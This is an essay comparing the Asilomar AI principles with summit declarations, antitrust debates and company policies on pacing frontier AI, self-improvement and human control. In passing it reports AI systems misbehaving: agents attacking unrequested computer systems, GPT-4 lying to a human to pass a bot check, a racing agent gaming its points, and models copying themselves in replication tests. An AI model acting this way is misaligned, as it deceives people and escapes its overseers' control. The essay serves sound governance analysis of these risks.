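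The two-team example also suggests that restraint by one company can do more good than these clauses imply. If A alone commits to a safety level of 0.9, B wins by setting its own level just below 0.7. A's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.35, but the chance of disaster drops from 60% to about 30%, because B can win without reducing safety as much. With other numbers, the leader could lose far more, and a company's investors would be unlikely to be satisfied with the result.

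Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a different answer, which he calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his own account. He describes imitation rather than the active cooperation in principle 5, though imitation has the advantage of not requiring rivals to agree to anything.

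### National races

Governments left racing out of the summit texts, but some discussed it in their domestic policies. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and the introduction says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI to allies. It also calls for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for government tests of the national security risks of frontier models, so calling it a plan to cut corners would be unfair. But it treats speed as an aim in itself, which gives the government less reason to welcome an agreement between American companies to hold back.

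China's stated position is closer to the language of principle 5. At a conference in Shanghai three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. But China also has competitive aims, and its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A country that is behind also has an obvious interest in cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much China's position would change if it took the lead.

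Companies that worry about safety have taken some part in this. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic asked for the next summit to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, as well as on AI's risks and economic effects. Amodei still wrote in November 2026 that authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and found that excessive trust in technology generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT, though the executives' views also diverged. The sample is small, but the trend fits the change from OpenAI's charter to the escape clauses of 2025.

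### From cutting corners to slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted to give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training.

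His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The common standards in the second step are more or less what principle 5 requires, but the limits on speed go beyond it.

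That difference matters in American competition law. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal without further inquiry, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An agreement to test models to the same standard would probably fall into the second group, while one to hold models back looks more like competitors restricting what they sell.

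The features that make a pause trustworthy can also make it harder to defend in court. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, as listed in a Lawfare analysis, would require several well-resourced laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The laboratories would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. This would be a detailed agreement among direct competitors about when to bring products to market, which competition law tends to condemn.

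Legal doubt may also have limited much milder cooperation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). This is about as close as two rivals had come to following principle 5. But they tested only models that were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the case as an example of how uncertainty about competition law can discourage joint work on unreleased systems. The lawyer Evan Miller is less worried, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

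The companies wanted more certainty than that, and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that established companies were protecting themselves from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Among the industry's critics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself at all.

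The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreed slowdown would favor whoever is ahead when it starts, and Amodei himself presents it as a way to do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. But a race would be just as dangerous even if the motive for slowing down were self-serving. The critics' objection is strongest against an exemption that lets companies set the terms.

Little more than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development in a way that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver,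 and Sam Altman had written that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements in favour of a slowdown are weak evidence of a secret pact, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against making them.

On 29 September 2026 the White House and six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can arrange internal controls and board oversight without talking to its rivals, as is also true of the duties in the summit texts.

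### Common limits

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on pretraining loss, or perplexity, that companies could adopt separately. This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better prediction and usually a more capable model. Each company would commit not to go below a common limit until people had become better, by some concrete measure, at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

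OpenAI also published the figures for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If that rate continues, companies have much less time to agree on a limit than the earlier trend suggested.

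Anthropic replied in early December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company welcomed the proposal, published its loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. One reason is that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

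Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge that such a limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down, and that companies could game it, for example with a model that never used the letter Z but was still extremely capable. Pachocki himself had named several problems, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories.

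Despite its flaws, this is the closest rivals have come to the common minimum that would have helped teams A and B, although it limits capability instead of requiring precautions. It also requires companies to disclose their progress, which Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests could be dangerous, though they acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. If two leading laboratories publish their loss curves, they can see more clearly how close the race is, but without those figures neither could tell whether the other was keeping to a limit.

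Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI does itself, how they divide up their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. But when the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible in a race, but without the evidence, rivals and the public must take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

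### Rivals and cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on weaknesses that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say they promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. Both are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They add that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

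This is real cooperation between rivals on safety, and neither company appears to have used the findings to embarrass the other. But it was easy because both had an interest in a secure internet and neither had to delay a product. The same was true in August, when the two companies and more than a hundred others signed an open letter urging organisations to strengthen their cyber defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Neither episode tested Principle 5 where it matters most, which is when being careful means falling behind.

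The December statement does not announce a pause in cryptographic research. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. This is the usual argument for staying in a race, but it is stronger here than in most cases because defenders need time to replace weak cryptography before someone attacks it.

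VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. He also reports that the National Security Agency sometimes slows the release of new models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration had dismissed the companies' request to slow down together as an attempt to shut out competitors. It seems to object less to slowing down than to letting the companies decide when to do it.

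## Limits on self-improving and self-replicating AI

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which the Asilomar participants agreed on in 2017, requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

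The principle allows a company to build an AI that improves itself, as long as the AI is kept under strict control. It doesn't specify who is responsible for this, though the builder is the obvious candidate. It also doesn't define "strict" or provide for anyone to check that the control is in place.

Principle 22 covers only some self-improving systems. It excludes a spelling checker that learns from its users' corrections, because that kind of improvement could not lead to rapid growth. The requirement that a system be "designed" to improve or replicate itself is more awkward. Many people would worry most about a model that copies itself onto another computer against its developer's wishes. Read strictly, principle 22 could exclude that model because nobody designed it to do so.

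### The feedback argument

*Life 3.0* opens with a story in which a secretive team at a technology company builds Prometheus, an AI that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at programming AI. It rewrites itself several times in a day, and each version is better than the last at programming its successor. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park. In the mid-1960s he predicted an "intelligence explosion" once "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI*, 2026).

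Feedback of this kind need not be explosive, and a simple growth model shows why:

dA/dt = cA^r

Here *A* is the ability of AI at AI research, and *c* stands for everything else that affects the pace, such as the number of chips and human researchers. The exponent *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If *r* is not 1, the time it takes to double *A* is

A^(1−r) × (2^(1−r) − 1) / (c(1 − r)).

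Starting from 2*A* instead of *A* multiplies this time by 2^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Length of the first five doublings (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |

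With *r* at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. With *r* at 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so an endless series of doublings would take only 41 months in total. Because ability can't become infinite, something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would have to stop the growth before then.

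If every copy of an AI makes another copy each month, the number of copies doubles every month until there are no computers left to run more. A thousand copies are harder to shut down than one, but they are no more intelligent. More copies can do more research, though, which can lead to more intelligent AI.

The value of *r* depends largely on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Suppose that doubling *A* makes research twice as fast. If the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, it still takes less time, and *r* is 1.5. If the easy ideas have run out and the next doubling needs 2.83 times as much research, it takes longer, and *r* is 0.5.

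Scarce computing power could also hold *r* down. Even a brilliant automated researcher has to wait for experiments to finish, and a company can't double its stock of chips through better ideas alone. The slowest human step can also limit progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to research companies. Under this law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the team works only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

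Anthropic doubts that these limits will hold for long. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI does well. Review can also be partly automated. Anthropic calculated that an automatic check of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But the check would have missed the other two-thirds, and a bottleneck still limits progress if it moves to another part of the work.

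### How much AI research AI does

By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 members of its research teams, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, but the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

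Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed what the eightfold figure implies for research. He reasons, as in Amdahl's law, that faster coding can raise total output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and an outsider can't easily settle the matter because it depends on how researchers use the time AI saves them.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code for training a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, compared with 23% for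 two human researchers in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next remains harder for models. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. That result is weaker evidence of good judgment because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the human's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

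OpenAI describes a similar division of work. Its researchers often run several agents at once to write code and carry out experiments, while people set priorities, assess results and decide what to develop or release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By late 2026, then, AI does most of the coding and much of the experimental work at leading companies, but people still make most decisions about direction.

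The best outside estimate of how this has affected the pace of progress comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a main estimate of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

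METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

This is some evidence that *r* is above 1, but not enough to say by how much. METR measured progress with an index of benchmark scores. If every ten-point gain on such an index corresponds to multiplying *A* by the same factor, scores rise in a straight line when *r* is 1 and increasingly steeply when *r* is higher. A doubling of the slope could mean that *r* is 1.5 and *A* has quadrupled, or that *r* is 1.1 and *A* has grown about a thousandfold.

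A single improvement in *c* would also make the line steeper, even without feedback. Something like that may have happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in its own index accelerated by 90% in April of that year, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. That was a better training method, which people could discover only once.

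Feedback would differ from another such jump in that the pace would keep rising. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings in much the same way, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Both rightly call the extrapolation naive, but the argument in *Life 3.0* no longer needs a fictional company to illustrate it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so the evidence may not get clearer soon.

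### From Beijing to Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention AI that improves or copies itself. Its closest passage refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could cover almost any way an AI might go wrong.

Scientists were more specific in March 2024, when a group including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes several limits, including one that rules out AI that could copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This limit covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials were enthusiastic, according to the research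 organisation FAR.AI, whose project hosted the meeting (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024).

Two months later, a government text addressed self-replication but not self-improvement. In paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement (the Australian government's copy), ministers recognise that severe risks could come from an AI's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They acknowledge "the necessity of preventing" misuse and misalignment, including by working with companies on safeguards such as meaningful human oversight. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release, presents this as a commitment, which is a little stronger than the statement itself.

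The ministers' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" came from people who test AI models. In 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals (later METR) used it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* for an AI's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. An AI can adapt in this sense, for example when a server goes offline, without becoming any better at designing AI, so the word "adaptation" doesn't bring self-improvement back into the ministers' text.

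The other half of the ministers' phrase may have come from Beijing. Both texts make the limit depend on "explicit human approval". The ministers also heard about the scientists' red lines at their Seoul session from Brian Tse, chief executive of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, who named autonomous replication as one of them. But the ministers published their statement that same day, so his speech probably came too late to affect the wording. The timing and the shared phrase make borrowing likely, but no public drafting record confirms it.

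Officials may have preferred replication partly because researchers already knew how to test for it. The tests break the process into stages, such as obtaining computing power or keeping a copy running, and a model attempts each stage in a controlled environment. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave four simple agents 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. By April 2025, in the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, the best model usually succeeded at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute's researchers still saw no credible threat because models failed at some essential stages, but models have improved a great deal since then.

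A test result also depends on what counts as replication. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had crossed the red line by copying themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the researchers had told the models to do this, so in the ministers' terms the models had permission. Copying files on request is also much easier than continuing to run on the internet while people try to shut the model down.

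### A laboratory that has given its approval

A company's managers could let an AI system run their research. The AI would choose the experiments, write the code, train its successor and hand the work over to it. The managers would have signed a document approving all of this, and they would watch the results on a dashboard.

Principle 22 applies because the managers have designed a system to improve itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth. The principle lets them proceed only under strict controls. Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement doesn't apply because it doesn't cover self-improvement, and in any case the AI has explicit approval and nobody has evaded oversight. The Beijing statement does apply, because it requires human assistance as well as approval, and people in this laboratory have stopped assisting.

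The texts come out differently for a model that copies itself to an outside computer without permission:

| Text | Approved, fully automated research | Unapproved copying |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 22 | Yes | Arguably not, since nobody designed the model to do it |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | No |
| IDAIS statement from Beijing | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.4 | No | Yes |

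The ministers did not agree on a threshold for automated research. They could have added one later, because they wanted thresholds for any severe risk and their examples were not a complete list. But the Paris summit's declaration of February 2025 contained no thresholds of any kind.

The gap matters because AI systems usually do research with their company's approval. Companies ask for this work, pay for it and advertise it, and OpenAI describes recursive self-improvement as something it is working towards. Approval is also a weak safeguard when one signature can cover thousands of experiments. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Oversight is more demanding than one-time approval because it has to continue after the project starts.

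Governments may have left out self-improvement, but not self-replication, because it seemed speculative in 2024 or because they didn't want to discourage research they hoped would make their economies richer. Neither explanation is documented. Companies went on to pursue self-improvement deliberately.

### AI research thresholds in company policies

Companies, by contrast, have shifted their focus from self-replication to self-improvement. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a more general checkpoint for autonomy and added a threshold for AI research. In April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement one of the three risks it tracks most closely and moved autonomous replication to a list of subjects for further research. The shift makes some sense for companies, because they work every day with models that speed up research but not with models that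 have escaped.

The thresholds differ considerably. Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 included one for AI that substantially accelerates progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's highest level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

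As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic's July 2026 version of the threshold requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the increase be plausibly attributable to AI automating research. Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's study to mean that the company had already met it.

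The dispute shows how hard it is to apply such a limit. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

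METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting outsiders see enough to disagree with it. Still, when reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, a company can honestly report a figure above or below two, and it has a commercial reason to prefer one of those answers.

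### The EU code and the call for red lines

The European Union has come closest to restoring both halves of principle 22. Its AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025 is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess the risk of losing control of their most advanced models, including through self-replication, self-improvement and AI that creates or improves other AI. Human approval doesn't exempt a company from the assessment, so the code would apply to the automated laboratory if its models were within the code's scope.

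Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code is one way to comply. The code therefore has more force than principle 22. Its main weakness, which the company policies share, is that each developer proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable.

Outside government, the Beijing red line became part of a larger campaign. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line and cites the Beijing statement. In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both non-profits, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, Tegmark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They asked governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement,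 by the end of 2026.

*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* doesn't endorse any particular red line, but the questions and answers published with this French text give as an example a prohibition on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This example restores self-improvement, which the ministers left out at Seoul. But it omits the Beijing statement's requirement of human assistance, so a laboratory with a signed approval would again fall outside the prohibition.

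Some people want to go further. At a meeting in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records support, though not a consensus, for an outright ban on AI that updates its own weights (the numbers set during training) in real time. Such a ban would be easier to state than a limit on speed, but it would not cover most of what companies do, because today's AI mainly improves its successors, which doesn't require changing its own weights while running.

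The participants recognised that AI already helps to improve AI and that the process is continuous, so any threshold will look arbitrary. They also expected governments to claim exemptions for national security. The objection about arbitrariness is fair but not decisive, since speed limits are arbitrary too and drivers and the police can still work with them. The harder problem is that nobody can reliably measure the speed of AI research.

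In a statement reproduced by Clark, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement on red lines that the Global Call urged them to reach by the end of the year.

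## Catastrophic risk, human control and superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement worries people mainly because it could produce AI that far outperforms humans and that nobody can control. Six of the Asilomar principles deal with that prospect. They cover alignment with human values (principle 10), the delegation of decisions to AI (16), how seriously to take advanced AI and its risks (19, 20 and 21), and whom superintelligence should serve (23). Governments left principle 23 out of the summit texts and included weaker versions of the other five.

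### Catastrophic, existential and severe

Principle 21 applies to all AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". An existential risk could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. The word "existential" doesn't appear in any of the summit texts. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and at Seoul ministers wrote about "severe" risks.

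The change makes little difference to testing, because officials can find out whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon without first settling whether an attack with it could end humanity. It matters more for setting priorities, because it removes the highest category for a government that ranks risks by size.

Delegates did discuss existential risk at Bletchley. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired a roundtable on losing control of frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of chairs' summaries, reports that the participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. The summary suggests that "potentially even a pause" in some frontier development might be suitable. But Britain published the summaries as the summit's host, not as its own policy,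 and no delegation signed them, so they are good evidence that officials heard the argument but not that their governments accepted it.

### Effort in proportion to expected impact

Under principle 21, AI risks must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The expected impact of a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills everyone, or about 8 billion people, the expected impact is 8 million deaths. A risk with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected impact of 5,000 deaths, so the extinction risk deserves far more effort even though it will almost certainly not happen. If the true chance of extinction is a hundred times smaller, the expected impact is still 80,000 deaths. These figures count only people alive today and would be much larger if they included future generations.

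The governments at Bletchley called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of actions to address them. They also resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and planned risk-based policies in each country. Understanding is therefore the firmest duty in the text, since action depends on what each government finds appropriate. The declaration doesn't tie the amount of effort to the size of the risk. At Seoul, ministers recognised the need to turn understanding into "proactive measures", which is closer to principle 21, but they didn't say how much effort these should involve either.

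There is a reasonable case for trying to understand the risk first. Nobody can work out the probability of extinction from past cases. If serious people put it anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, the expected impact ranges from 800 million deaths to 8,000, which gives a finance ministry little guidance. Expected impact also measures only how much a risk matters, not whether spending will reduce it. When nobody knows how to make a system safe, research may be the most useful thing to fund.

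Uncertainty is a poor reason for doing little. A government that considered 1 in 10 and 1 in a million equally likely would have to plan for a chance of about 1 in 20, because the higher estimate dominates the average. A duty to understand risks also becomes an excuse for delay unless someone decides how much understanding is enough. The Bletchley Declaration does not specify this, though ministers later tried to with their plan for shared thresholds.

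Principle 20 similarly calls for care and resources because advanced AI could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, gives a much more ordinary reason for calling this "a unique moment to act", which is that people already use AI in areas such as housing, transport and health, and will probably use it more. Governments used the word "transformative" only for AI's opportunities and positive potential.

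### Human values and human intent

Under Principle 10, highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". The Bletchley Declaration refers instead to "alignment with human intent".

Intent is what the person building or using a system wants it to do. A system can fail to do this even when it does exactly what it was trained to do. The Brookings essay *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an AI agent that developers wanted to win a racing game but trained to collect as many points as possible. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished a race. In another example, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a test that keeps bots off websites, and it did so by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight, though the researchers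 hadn't wanted it to lie.

Human values are broader than an owner's intent. If an owner wanted to swindle pensioners, an AI that understood this and was aligned only with the owner's intent would write the fraudulent letters, whereas one aligned with human values would refuse.

The Bletchley Declaration lists "intentional misuse", which would include fraud, as a source of risk separate from failures to align AI with human intent. Together, the two categories cover much of what Asilomar principle 10 covers with the word "values". They leave out harmful uses that the people in charge don't regard as misuse. For example, if a company planned to keep teenagers on its app all night, an AI that followed the company's intent perfectly would make the plan work better.

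Intent is a more practical target than values, though, because a developer can ask users whether a system did what they meant. People have argued about values for thousands of years. Principle 2 of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list includes "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the questions that need research funding. Principle 10 therefore requires alignment with human values before anyone had settled which values those should be. Governments that disagree about religion, free speech and the role of the state could hardly have agreed on an answer in a summit declaration.

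The loss of the demand for assurance is more serious. Under principle 10, designers should be able to show that a system will stay aligned for as long as it runs. At Bletchley, governments named alignment as a source of risk but didn't ask anyone to demonstrate that a system is aligned. The Seoul ministers went a little further and called it necessary to prevent "misalignment", but the Australian government's copy of their statement doesn't specify what a model should be aligned with.

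### Delegation and oversight

Under principle 16, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI, and people should set the objectives. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "appropriate human oversight", and the Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to "meaningful human oversight".

Suppose a city council wants AI to decide who gets social housing. Under Principle 16, the council must first ask whether a machine should decide this at all. If the only requirement is human oversight, the council can treat that question as settled and have an official check the results. If the official has thirty seconds for each case and almost always approves the computer's decision, the oversight probably isn't meaningful, but neither summit text gives a test for meaningful oversight. The Seoul ministers were also fairly keen on delegation, praising "automated procedures" as a way to improve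 public services.

The verdict is still "weakened", because the choice about whether to delegate is gone. But oversight is stricter in one respect, because it has to continue after the decision to delegate, whereas principle 16 doesn't rule out permanent delegation. A country that voted to let an AI run its government, with objectives chosen by the voters, would arguably comply with principle 16, but it would be hard to call the result meaningful human oversight. Principle 16 also doesn't specify which humans choose. In the housing example, it could be the council or the people who need homes.

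The chairs' summary of Teo's roundtable goes further than either text: "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". It doesn't give an example. The United States and China later named an extreme one in talks outside the summits, agreeing to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes.

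### The British draft of October 2023

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Britain sent the other participants a draft declaration dated 16 October. Three days later, the Bloomberg report *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted parts of it. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
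|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Importance of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| Source of possible catastrophe | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| What developers should measure and reduce | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
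| Tests | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| Safe design and use of AI in general | "must" | "should" |

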